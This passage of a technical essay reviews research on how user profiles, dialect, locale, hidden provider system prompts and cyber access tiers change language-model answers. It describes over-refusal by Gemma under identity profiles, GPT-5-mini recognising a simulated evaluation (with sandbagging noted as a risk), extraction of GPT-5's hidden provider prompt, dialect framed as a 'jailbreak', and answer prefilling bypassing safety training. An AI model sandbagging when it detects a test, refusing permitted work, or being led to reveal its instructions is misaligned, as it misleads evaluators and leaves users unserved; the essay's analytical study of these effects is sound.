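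On a second set of prompts, for creative writing, Qwen leaked in 21.3% of answers with both placements, compared with 0.5% with no location. Baseline rates were higher on this set, between 0.2% and 0.8%, possibly because stories naturally have a setting.

The leak count can be too high or too low. A program searched the first 500 characters of each answer for the country's name or any word in the name longer than three letters. For a user in the Solomon Islands, any answer that mentions "islands" would count as a leak. For a user in Australia, a chase through Sydney would not count unless "Australia" also appeared, although Col and Chan print such a scene, by Gemini, as an example of leakage. Accidental matches can't be very common, because Llama's answers without a location produced only eight leaks in 19,300. Missed references to cities, dialects and customs are the larger worry, and Col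 and Chan describe their leak rates as a lower bound.

For Llama, the paper lists 1,714 leaks with the profile block and gives the rate as 22.29%, but 1,714 is only 8.9% of 19,300 answers. A rate of 22.29% would need about 4,300 leaks. Either the count or the rate is wrong, or the block condition had far fewer answers than the others. At 8.9%, the block would have less than half the effect of the system prompt on Llama, whereas the published rates make them about equal.

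The paper's headline figure, a 793-fold increase, is also imprecise. It comes from dividing 31.72% by a rounded 0.04%, whereas dividing the counts, 6,121 by 8, gives 765. With only eight leaks in the denominator, a few more or fewer would change the ratio by hundreds. The rise of nearly 32 percentage points is much less sensitive to such changes.

Leakage also varied by region. Averaged over the placements, it was highest for users in Oceania in all five models, and lowest or nearly lowest for users in Asia. With the system prompt, Claude's rate for Oceania was roughly 6%, or 1.62 times its worldwide average. Col and Chan looked for an explanation in national statistics and found a weak negative correlation with enrolment in higher education (−0.20) and none with income or internet use.

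Col and Chan then tried to remove the effect from Llama and Qwen by training them on thousands of examples in which different countries led to the same neutral answer. Llama's rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%. Both changes are well within chance. Col and Chan interpret Qwen's result as resistance to the training, but a change of 0.08 percentage points doesn't support any interpretation.

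### What the word "Unknown" does

Is it the country that changes the answer, or the mere presence of a profile? Col and Chan call the effect of the profile's frame structural and the effect of its content semantic. To separate them, they kept the frame and replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama's rate was 0.48% with the block, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, against 0.04% with no profile. They write the relationship as

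λ_c = λ₀ · α_struct · α_sem

where λ₀ is the rate with no profile, λ_c is the rate with a country, and the two α terms are the factors due to frame and content. On their figures the frame alone multiplies leakage by between 12 and 72.

The three rates aren't directly comparable because they count different things. According to the appendix, an answer in the "Unknown" condition counted as a leak if it contained the token "Unknown", while in the other conditions the program looked for the name of a country. Col and Chan don't state whether the search was case-sensitive. If it wasn't, a story about an explorer who sets out into the unknown would count as a leak. Nobody reports how often the word "unknown" occurs in answers written without a profile, so the 0.04% is the wrong baseline for that condition.

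Some of the leaks are real, such as Llama's references to "the kingdom of Unknown" and to holiday spots for "Unknown locals". But the wording of the system prompt somewhat encourages them, because "a user in Unknown" puts the word where grammar requires a place name. The version with "Location: Unknown", which reads like a half-completed form, leaked only a fifth as often. The result may therefore have more to do with an awkward sentence than with profiles in general.

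Taken at face value, the frame's effect is still a small part of the total. With the system prompt, the frame explains about 2 of the 21.6 percentage points, and the country explains the rest. The paper gives the semantic factor as 8 to 11, which roughly fits the system prompt and the combination, but the published rates for the block imply a factor of 46.

Two more counts would settle most of this: how often "unknown" appears in answers without a profile, and how often real countries appear when the location is "Unknown". The second would be more useful to a service, because templates often fill an empty field with "Unknown", "null" or "N/A", and a customer who declined to give a location may get different answers from one whose prompt has no location line.

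### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Users also reveal things about themselves through the way they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared this with stating an identity directly. In some conditions the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while in others the user wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, without stating an identity. In every condition, the model had to respond in one sentence to an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics.

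The study tested two open models. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so all the findings on refusals come from Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives Gemma's results for the 2,201 prompts in each condition.

| What the prompt contained | All refusals | Rate | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, standard English | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| No profile, AAVE | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| No profile, Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
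| "White" profile | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| "Black" profile | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| "Singaporean" profile | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |

Adding a White profile raised the rate by 16 points, and changing "White" to "Black" raised it another 8. In this experiment, unlike Col and Chan's, the presence of a profile mattered more than its content. But every profile also gave a gender and an occupation, so some of the 16 points may have come from those details. A profile with only the occupation would have shown how much of the increase came from mentioning race at all.

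Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The table supports this for Singlish (0.8% against 4.5%) but not for AAVE, whose rate is slightly higher than that of standard English, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The model looks permissive towards AAVE only in comparison with the Black profile, and those two conditions differ mainly in that one includes a profile.

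Of the 1,743 refusals, 98% were requests for clarification, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which is a sensible reply to "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Haq and Saldías count these requests as refusals because the user doesn't get the sentence and has to ask again, and because a real need for clarification should be equally common in all six conditions. This reasoning supports treating them as an inconvenience to the user, but it doesn't show that the profile triggered a safety mechanism. One would expect such a mechanism to appear in the 38 explicit refusals, and those were most common for the White profile.

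To show that identity was the trigger, Haq and Saldías picked out 706 prompts with mixed results, meaning that Gemma refused them in some conditions and answered them in others. Among the 4,248 responses to these prompts, the difference between the Black and White profiles had a Z of 11.32. Z is the difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. (Six conditions and 4,248 responses imply 708 prompts, perhaps because two of them appear twice.)

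Mixed prompts, which Gemma refused under some profiles and answered under others, are weak evidence that the profile affects refusals. If Gemma refused a prompt 30% of the time regardless of profile, six attempts would still produce a mixture of refusals and answers 88% of the time. An A/A test, which uses the same profile for all six attempts, would have shown how many mixed prompts to expect by chance.

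Selecting these prompts also makes the gap look bigger. It discards about 1,500 prompts on which all six conditions agreed, nearly all of which Gemma always answered. The Black profile has 182 more refusals than the White one with or without those prompts, but that difference is 26% of the 708 selected prompts and 8% of the full set of 2,201. On the full set, the same test gives a Z of about 6.4.

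Even so, Gemma did respond differently to the two profile sentences, and the selection doesn't explain the difference. Both profiles got the same prompts, so the fairest test uses only those where one profile got a refusal and the other an answer. These prompts are mixed by definition, so the selection can't have removed any. The published totals allow at most about 360 of them, which makes Z at least 9.6. But the test used only one fixed sentence for each identity, so it is unclear how far the difference extends to Black and White users. Haq and Saldías also write that they added the profile to the system prompt, but their printed template has it in the user's message. Claude's results on location show how much placement can matter.

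### When a profile makes the answer safer

A service that gives medical or financial advice has good reason to tell the model more than the minimum about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions like those people post on Reddit about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of the advice from 1 to 7.

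With no information about the user, o3 rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". When it rated the same answers for a highly vulnerable user, perhaps someone with a chronic illness and heavy debts, the score dropped to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This part of the study changed only the information given to o3, so the drop is evidence about how to evaluate answers, not about how a profile changes them.

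In the next experiment, Kempermann and colleagues did change the model's input, adding one, three or five facts to the question, such as "I have $15,000 in credit card debt". For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from about 3 to almost 4. The facts that professionals thought most relevant had about the same effect as those that users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were largely the same. Ratings made with and without knowledge of the full profile still differed by about one point.

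An improvement of less than one point on a scale scored by a model is modest evidence. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and metadata can sway automated judges too. But the direction of the change makes sense, because a budgeting plan that suits most people may be dangerous for someone about to miss a rent payment, and a model can allow for that only if it has the information.

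The retailer's shop assistant could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer's profile mentions that she has little strength in her hands, advice to twist the lid of the pressure cooker firmly is worse for her than for others. A tester who recorded only that the profile changed the answer would list the profile as an influence and might recommend removing it. The tester also has to judge whether the change makes the answer better or worse for that customer.

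### Locale is not language

Someone testing `locale` can easily confuse the effect of region with that of language. If the retailer sends an English question with en-GB and its French translation with fr-CA, and the answers differ, the cause could be the field, the language of the message or both. The tester also needs the other two combinations, English with fr-CA and French with en-GB. Both are realistic; many people in Montreal, for example, write in English.

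Language alone gives a model little information about location. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country but which don't name one, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 locales.

Counting American answers is harder than it sounds, because some of them are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the share of local answers that happen to match the American one:

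B_US = P_obs − P_exp

For questions in languages other than English, the average model gave the American answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. The bias is the difference, 24 points. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

Not all of this is error, because the measure counts an American answer even if it is one item in a list. The largest group, 17.5% of responses, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. If someone asks in Korean for "my" international dialling code, a list with Korea, the United States and Japan is arguably a fair reply to a vague question. In another 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a French speaker who asked when the constitution was signed got only the date and place for the US Constitution, 1787 in Philadelphia.

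Within a language, the models favoured countries with more speakers. In French, France appeared more often than its share of the correct answers, and Haiti, Congo and Mali less often. In English, the United States appeared more often, and Australia, New Zealand and South Africa less often. The logarithm of population explains 41% of the variation between locales.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, increased the American bias and tended to reduce the bias between countries that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models list more possible answers per question, and that this increase had a 0.95 correlation with the increase in American bias. So the assistants cover more countries, usually including the United States.

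These defaults can give the kitchen retailer's customers wrong answers. If a customer in Montreal asks in French what voltage her rice cooker needs, a model that assumes she is in France will say 230 volts, which is wrong for Canada. A model that assumes the United States will say 120, which is right only because Canada uses the same voltage. The same assumption gives the customer in Leeds the wrong answer, because the UK uses 230 volts. In both cases the model needs the region from `locale`, because the message doesn't show where the customer is.

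Stating the region helps, but models still sometimes wrongly give the American answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" in front. Among models that got more than 70% right, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. This share can rise even when the number of such mistakes falls. For example, if a model goes from 100 mistakes with 20 American answers to 20 mistakes with 10, the share rises from 20% to 50% while the number halves.

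### Localisation that people want

A Canadian answer to the rice cooker question would not be considered leakage. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes much more ambitious adaptation, including a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the local dialect, culture and law.

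The same field can therefore have a wanted effect on one question and an unwanted effect on another. Answers about voltage, currency, emergency numbers and consumer rights should change with the region, while a metaphor about time or the method for opening a pressure cooker should stay much the same. If an audit averaged both kinds of question into a single rate of change for the `locale` field, a service that localises nothing would look better than one that localises correctly.

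Some questions don't belong clearly in either group. An answer about a disputed border or a religious custom might change to respect local law, to suit local taste, or to please a government, and the wording could look alike in all three cases. It helps if the provider has stated in advance what it will not change. In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

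The word "intentionally" limits what an outside test can establish. A tester can find that including a country in the system message shifts answers about politics, but not whether anyone intended the shift. The studies of football fans and of countries suggest that such shifts can happen unintentionally, for example when someone adds the user's country to get prices right. The commitment also covers only OpenAI's own products. Companies that build on the API write their own system prompts, which may also include the user's country.

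## 2025–2026: Prompts that API providers add without showing them

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, read hidden text before the conversation in addition to any system prompt the developer wrote. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent the model only the words "current date" through the API on 15 August, with no tools attached, and got the answer "2025-08-15". A model can't learn the date of a future request during training, so something on OpenAI's side must have supplied it.

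He then added his own system prompt, "speak french". The model gave the same date in French, so his prompt hadn't replaced OpenAI's. This doesn't show which prompt the model would follow if the two conflicted, because it could follow both here.

GPT-5 resisted requests to reveal the rest of the text, but a user named Tommy Hughes got it to print what looked like a full provider prompt. This text gave the date, described the model as "an AI assistant accessed via an API", and set a "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 (the minimum necessary) to 10 (as much detail as possible). The model was to treat this as a default and defer to any length the developer or user requested. The text ended with a list of channels (labelled streams for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer) and the line "Juice: 64".

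The two numbers look like settings. OpenAI's API has a verbosity field (low, medium or high) and a reasoning-effort field, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. If the server turns those values into the oververbosity and Juice scores, both fields act as prompt text. A single extraction can't establish this, so a test would have to change one field, extract the prompt again and check whether the matching number changed.

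A second extraction with the same date appeared on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread addressed *TO OPENAI*. Hughes's text broke off partway through a sentence about output that might be "parsed by code or displayed". The forum version continued with "in an app that might not support special formatting" and told the model to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless explicitly asked to use them. It also gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, as October 2024.

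### How far to trust an extracted prompt

Willison's date test doesn't depend on the model being honest or accurate about itself. The model gave the correct date, and anyone could repeat the test a day later to see if the answer had changed. The test shows that the model was given the date, but it doesn't reveal the text around it.

Extracted wording is weaker evidence because a model asked for its prompt generates likely text, as it does for any other request. Its training data may include leaked prompts, as well as thousands of conversations that open with a prompt in the same format. The model is therefore likely to answer with a fluent, correctly formatted prompt even if the real one is different or doesn't exist. Repeating the question doesn't rule this out, since the model may invent the same text each time.

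Developers had already faced this doubt in September 2024, when one of them started the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. He had told GPT-4o mini to repeat its system message, and it kept printing "You are trained on data up to October 2023", which he hadn't written. Given a system message with almost no content, the model replied, "Yes, that's correct!", as if a user had just told it about its training. Another participant asked whether the sentence was a hallucination, then reproduced it with a different output format. In the same thread, when the system message was "This is a lie, don't believe it:", the model gave a made-up cutoff of January 2022.

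An OpenAI employee then confirmed that the company appended a knowledge cutoff sentence to the system message for GPT-4o mini. So the extraction was correct in the one case the provider checked, though a single short sentence is much easier to recover accurately than a page of instructions.

The token-counting method described earlier would have missed the cutoff sentence. For one request, the developer's program counted 11 input tokens, excluding the extra sentence, and the API also reported 11. The sentence is about a dozen tokens long, so OpenAI evidently left it out of the count.

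A model can also report its prompt correctly and still be wrong about itself. GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and attributed this to its system prompt, according to dmarkin in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*. OpenAI's documentation puts the cutoff at 31 August 2025. The model also declined to "state reliably" facts from after June 2024, although its knowledge extended about 14 months further. A forum participant who offered to raise the problem with "the team" reproduced it and suspected the "platform-provided system prompt", but warned that asking a model about itself is generally a poor method. The model's answers alone can't show whether OpenAI's prompt contained an outdated line or the model remembered one from training.

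Matching extractions are stronger evidence if they are independent. Of the two from August 2025, the forum poster's includes the end of a sentence that Hughes's lacks, so the poster can't have copied that part from Hughes. The two therefore support each other better than identical texts would, but both came from the same model, which could have memorised the text. Willison found similar oververbosity wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT and concluded that Hughes's version was probably accurate. He also asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, and it answered "about 3/10". His question supplied the unusual word but not the number. The answer is only weak support for the extracted text, because a model that rates itself as concise would probably have given 2, 3 or 4 anyway.

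OpenAI has since documented part of this. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. That settles whether GPT-5.5 has the date, but the guide doesn't explain how the model gets it or show any text that surrounds it. *Using GPT-5.6* describes the verbosity and effort fields but doesn't repeat the advice about dates, and *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention the date or a provider prompt.

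The GPT-6 guide contains a strong hint that the effort setting is written into the prompt. Servers save money by caching: they store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later request starts with exactly the same text. OpenAI advises developers to keep the request's reasoning effort unchanged "to preserve the prompt prefix for caching", and offers a separate item, placed later in the conversation, for changing it. If changing the field breaks the match, its value is probably part of the opening text. This supports the view that Juice is an effort setting, but the evidence comes from a model released a year after GPT-5.

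### From a setting to a line of text

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss family of models in August 2025, so anyone can run them, and it published the message format it trained them on. A developer can therefore set a field and read the exact text it produces, without having to extract it.

OpenAI's sample code sets the reasoning effort to high and the conversation's start date to 28 June 2025. A program called a renderer then writes the system message, which opens with the model's identity and knowledge cutoff, followed by "Current date: 2025-06-28", "Reasoning: high" and the list of valid channels. Setting the effort to low changes only the word "high" in that message. If the developer adds function tools, the renderer adds a line to the system message specifying which channel the model should use to call them, and puts the tool definitions in a separate message.

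The gpt-oss text about channels matches Hughes's extraction word for word: "Valid channels: analysis, commentary, final. Channel must be included for every message." This makes it more credible that his text came from a real OpenAI format. It doesn't prove that every line was in GPT-5's prompt that day, because a model trained on the format could reproduce the text without having it in its prompt. The effort line also differs between the two, giving the level as a word in gpt-oss and as a number in the GPT-5 text.

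The format also explains why OpenAI's instructions can override a developer's. What most developers call the system prompt goes into a developer message, which comes after the system message and has lower priority. The full order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If GPT-5 uses a similar arrangement, a system prompt that a developer sends through the API ranks second, below OpenAI's own system message.

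Developers who run gpt-oss themselves control both levels, so they can measure the influence of a provider prompt directly, for example by changing only the date line and comparing the answers. The results might not carry over to GPT-5, but they would show how large such effects can be in a related model.

An informal test from 2023 suggests that a date in the prompt can affect a model's output even when the task is unrelated to dates. Rob Lynch, whose result Willison reposted, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Across 477 completions for each month, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5% that was far too large to attribute to chance. But he tested only one task and two months on a model that is now old, so the result supports little beyond keeping dates fixed in experiments.

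### When the developer's date and the provider's date disagree

By February 2026, a participant in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* had posted a provider prompt extracted from GPT-5.2. It is longer than the GPT-5 text and focuses more on style.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 August 2025 | no date in the posted text |
| Formatting | avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless asked | suit the intended audience; no emojis unless asked |
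| Tone | no instruction | warm, honest and direct; no openings such as "Great question" |
| What the developer can override | length and formatting | all the style defaults |
| Oververbosity | 3 | 3 |
| Juice | 64 | 25 |

The person who posted the GPT-5.2 text had set reasoning effort to "none". The model and the effort setting both changed, so the comparison can't show whether the lower effort explains the lower Juice number. A value of 25 for "none" is also odd if Juice does measure effort.

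The same thread began with a small test of conflicting dates. A developer was building an evaluation in which an agent reads search results from a particular day and chooses the best date for an event. He told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, when the real date was 12 February. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5-mini followed the system message and gave 12 February, with an explanation that the developer's instruction conflicted with that message. Willison's French test didn't create a conflict of this kind.

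GPT-5.2 may have obeyed because its prompt gives explicit instructions priority over the defaults, or because OpenAI trained it differently. One answer per model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The developer's complaint holds either way, because he wanted to compare how well models schedule events, and his test also measured how they resolve contradictory dates, a problem his real users would never create.

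Attaching a tool can bring the date back into the model's context. In August 2026, the forum thread *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* described a comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer in Bogotá sent a system message with the local date, Thursday 13 August, when it was already Friday in UTC. The model answered Thursday without tools and Friday with OpenAI's web search tool attached, although it never ran a search.

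The two requests differed in only one field, and the answer changed in a way that would be hard to produce by guessing. The input count rose from 61 tokens to 4,497, so here OpenAI did count the text that came with the tool. When asked about other dates in its context, the model quoted a sentence giving Friday's date. Its account of its own prompt is more credible than usual here because two other kinds of evidence support it.

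The developer tried to restore the local date by marking it as authoritative, repeating it after the user's message, adding the time zone, and setting the time zone in the tool's location field, but none of these worked. Between 4 p.m. and midnight Vancouver time every day in winter, the kitchen retailer's shop assistant, if it had web search, could promise a customer there delivery on the wrong day. The fault would not appear in Leeds in winter, because British time then matches UTC. A tester who compared the two regions in the evening could easily blame `locale` for the difference.

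### Why the real date spoils a simulation

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (September 2025), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs complained that the injected date revealed the simulation to the model. His example simulation was set on 10 August 2026. GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that this conflicted with "my system date of September 17, 2025" and considered asking the user whether to simulate from the 2026 date. In another trace, it described the simulation as simplified and remarked on how easily suppliers accepted payment.

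A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real. For example, it may sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). Petersson's traces show that GPT-5-mini recognised the simulation, but not that its results changed. He published no comparison with a run in which the two dates matched.

One commenter asked why Andon Labs didn't use the current date instead of a simulated one. The reply was that nobody could then repeat the same test on later models. Andon Labs had chosen a future date so that newer models wouldn't know of events after it. But the gap between the simulated date and the real one, which was 327 days when Petersson's trace was made, would be different for every model tested later, so even an unchanged test would give each model a slightly different prompt.

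Ted, writing on behalf of OpenAI, suggested an API parameter for overriding the date and promised to take a serious look at it. He wrote that OpenAI was generally happy to give people more control and transparency but worried about "death by a thousand papercuts", because dozens of individually harmless options would together make the API confusing. When asked again, he replied that the API team was mostly in favour but had higher priorities.

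OpenAI doesn't appear to have added the override. The developer in Bogotá couldn't find one in August 2026, and OpenAI's API changelog lists none between late May and 5 November 2026. On 30 October, OpenAI added an experimental option that gives a model periodic reminders of the current time. It is off by default and exists only in the Agents API, a service for running agents on OpenAI's systems. Andon Labs wants to remove the real time from a session, but this option adds it.

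An override would solve only part of the problem. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that a deployed model will usually have internet access and can find the date there. A model without it could infer that it is probably in a test, and an imitation internet set in the future would contain inconsistencies. This is a good reason not to expect a date field to make simulations convincing. The case for reproducibility still holds, because many tests, including the scheduling one, need no internet and only require the same input each time.

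### Should providers publish the text?

Willison argued that API customers should know everything the model receives. He wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. The developers in *TO OPENAI* complained more specifically that a knowledge cutoff can make a model reject newer facts that an application has looked up for it, and that a UTC date is wrong for some customers. One person building an app gave up on GPT-5 because it wouldn't produce code blocks without a special system prompt, as one would expect from an instruction to avoid Markdown.

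They also objected that the date disrupts caching. It comes near the start of the prompt and changes at midnight UTC, and each change invalidates the cache for all the text that follows it. OpenAI itself advises developers to put fixed text first and changing text last.

These developers wanted the added text disclosed and a way to turn it off. OpenAI's papercuts argument is about adding options, so it applies to the off switch but not to disclosure, since publishing the text would add no options.

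The OpenAI employee who confirmed the GPT-4o mini sentence said the company had added it because the model was more likely to get recent events wrong without it, and because OpenAI couldn't count on every developer to read the documentation and write the sentence themselves. He admitted that the change was annoying for some and hoped it would help more often than it hurt. But he agreed with critics that OpenAI should have told people about it, calling the lack of documentation "a miss" and proposing a page listing all such changes.

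Safety is a better reason for providers to withhold things. In the same thread, the employee said OpenAI would not let developers write the opening of a model's answer, because this was so effective that it got around some of the safety training. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that a model's unedited reasoning may reveal rules that the company running the model didn't intend to show. Similarly, someone who can read the exact wording of a rule against misuse can look for requests it doesn't cover. Petersson speculated that the date might be a patch for some safety risk, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and the extracted lines about emojis and bullet lists don't obviously need to be secret.

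Anthropic's practice suggests that a provider can publish many safety instructions too. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes the prompts that the company releases for its web and mobile apps, which include rules on weapons, malicious code and child safety. Willison values them as a "missing manual" because users can learn from them what the product does and what its makers had to correct. But Anthropic left out the instructions for the apps' tools, and a leaked copy contained 6,471 tokens for the search tool alone. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, so developers can't use them to work out what their own applications receive.

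Leaks weaken the case for secrecy further. Determined people can often recover a hidden prompt, at least roughly, while ordinary developers don't see it and may spend days looking for a fault in their own code. If a provider has a rule it can't safely publish, it could still publish the rest of the prompt and include a version number for the whole prompt in each response. Testers would then know when the hidden text had changed and which tests to rerun.

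## 2026: Access tiers, user identifiers and fallback models

A provider prompt can be the same for every developer, but during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made other safeguards depend on who was calling the API. Most of these safeguards concern cybersecurity and biology, where a model that helps defenders or researchers can often help attackers too.

### Identity checks and rerouted traffic

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send to repair the code and an attacker might send to find a way in. Because the request is the same in both cases, OpenAI decided to take the sender's identity into account. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request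 access for a whole team.

OpenAI introduced a new kind of fallback for everyone else. According to its *Cyber Safety*, it used classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. API request logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, so some programmers might have noticed only that the answers had got worse. OpenAI promised notices in all its clients within days.

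OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Affected accounts could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

Under an account-level check, a developer who analyses malware on Monday could ask about a web page's layout on Tuesday and get an answer from GPT-5.2, though nothing in Tuesday's request would explain why. Two testers whose accounts have different histories may therefore get different results from identical experiments.

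### From three access levels to the Daybreak tiers

By June, OpenAI had three levels of access. The default was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with "more precise" safeguards, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported that Blue gave approved security teams general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Red added models trained specially for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE, Blue covered scanning code and analysing malware, but testing whether a new vulnerability could be exploited required Red. OpenAI's model catalogue page *Daybreak Blue* lists `gpt-5.6-sol` as the version behind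 the name, so Daybreak Blue was an existing model with different safeguards.

By the end of November, the effect of a tier depended on the model. The table simplifies the rules that OpenAI published.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | usually standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
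| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, with separate approval |

As an exception, a Blue user of GPT-6 Astra can get fewer refusals if her organisation has approval for Red. The effect of her own tier therefore depends on both the model and her organisation's status, a three-way interaction.

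Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for a project or a group of users. An API request can then specify a tier with the field `access_programs.cyber`, which accepts `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, if the request omits this field, the server chooses a tier using the model's own cyber tier and the account's permissions. For some models, this means Blue if the project has approval and standard safeguards if it doesn't. GPT-6.1 Terra gets standard safeguards whenever the field is missing, even in an approved project.

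The kitchen retailer's server accepts whatever `plan` value a request contains, but OpenAI's server checks the account, so a caller who writes `daybreak_red` without approval gets an error. The response has its own `access_programs` field, which reports the tier that the server applied. But if the server applied standard safeguards because the project lacked approval for Blue, the field contains null instead of `standard`. A logging program that treats null as missing data would lose those cases.

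An approved tester can measure the effect of a tier by sending the same prompt to GPT-6 Sol with `standard` and then with `daybreak_blue`. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* confirms that an approved project can still choose standard safeguards this way. Both requests come from the same account, so differences between accounts can't explain the result. The tester should wait about 15 minutes after an administrator changes the project's settings, because changes can take that long to apply. She also has to use the right endpoint, because OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra always has standard safeguards on Chat Completions, one of the company's two main endpoints for text.

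OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing products. Results from an approved project therefore don't apply to the shop assistant, because its customers would always get standard safeguards.

### One customer or every customer

Trusted Access applies to the developer or the developer's staff. OpenAI doesn't normally know which of the developer's customers sent a request, since all their requests arrive with the same secret key. The developer can use the optional `safety_identifier` field to send a stable code for each end user, such as a hash of an email address (a scrambled form that conceals the address).

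According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the identifier field affects who may lose access when suspicious activity crosses a threshold on models that OpenAI classifies as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If an organisation has not sent a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access to those models. If it has, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. Blocked requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`.

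Suppose the shop assistant runs on one of these models and one customer keeps asking it for malware. Without identifiers, the customer in Leeds might be unable to ask about her pressure cooker for up to a week. Identifiers make it possible to block only the person asking for malware. `safety_identifier` is documented as a way to determine who faces the consequences, with no stated effect on how a classifier judges a message. Even with identifiers, an organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

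OpenAI uses the same field for risky biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5, with longer-lasting consequences. It may first delay a suspected user's streamed answer, which would normally appear piece by piece, until further checks finish. If it is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently can't reverse the block. If a developer mistakenly sends the same identifier for two customers, one customer's violation could therefore permanently lock out the other.

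The safety identifier is a field in the endpoints for text and images, but the endpoint for live voice takes it in the `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier` header. Identifiers don't carry over between endpoints, so a retailer that added voice calls to its app could leave those customers without identifiers if it didn't set the header. Sending `session_id` as the identifier would also be a mistake, because the same customer would look like a new person in every conversation.

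Data storage arrangements affect these checks too. OpenAI doesn't keep data from organisations with Zero Data Retention, and it applies extra checks to their individual requests. One suspicious message can therefore return a `cyber_policy` error, sometimes halfway through a streamed answer, even though the same message from an ordinary account might get through. Few testers would think to check the data storage arrangement when investigating refusals.

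An audit that changed only `safety_identifier` on harmless requests would probably find no influence, which would be correct for those requests. To observe the field's other effects, the tester would have to send suspicious traffic until someone lost access, so the provider's documentation is better evidence for this field than an experiment.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

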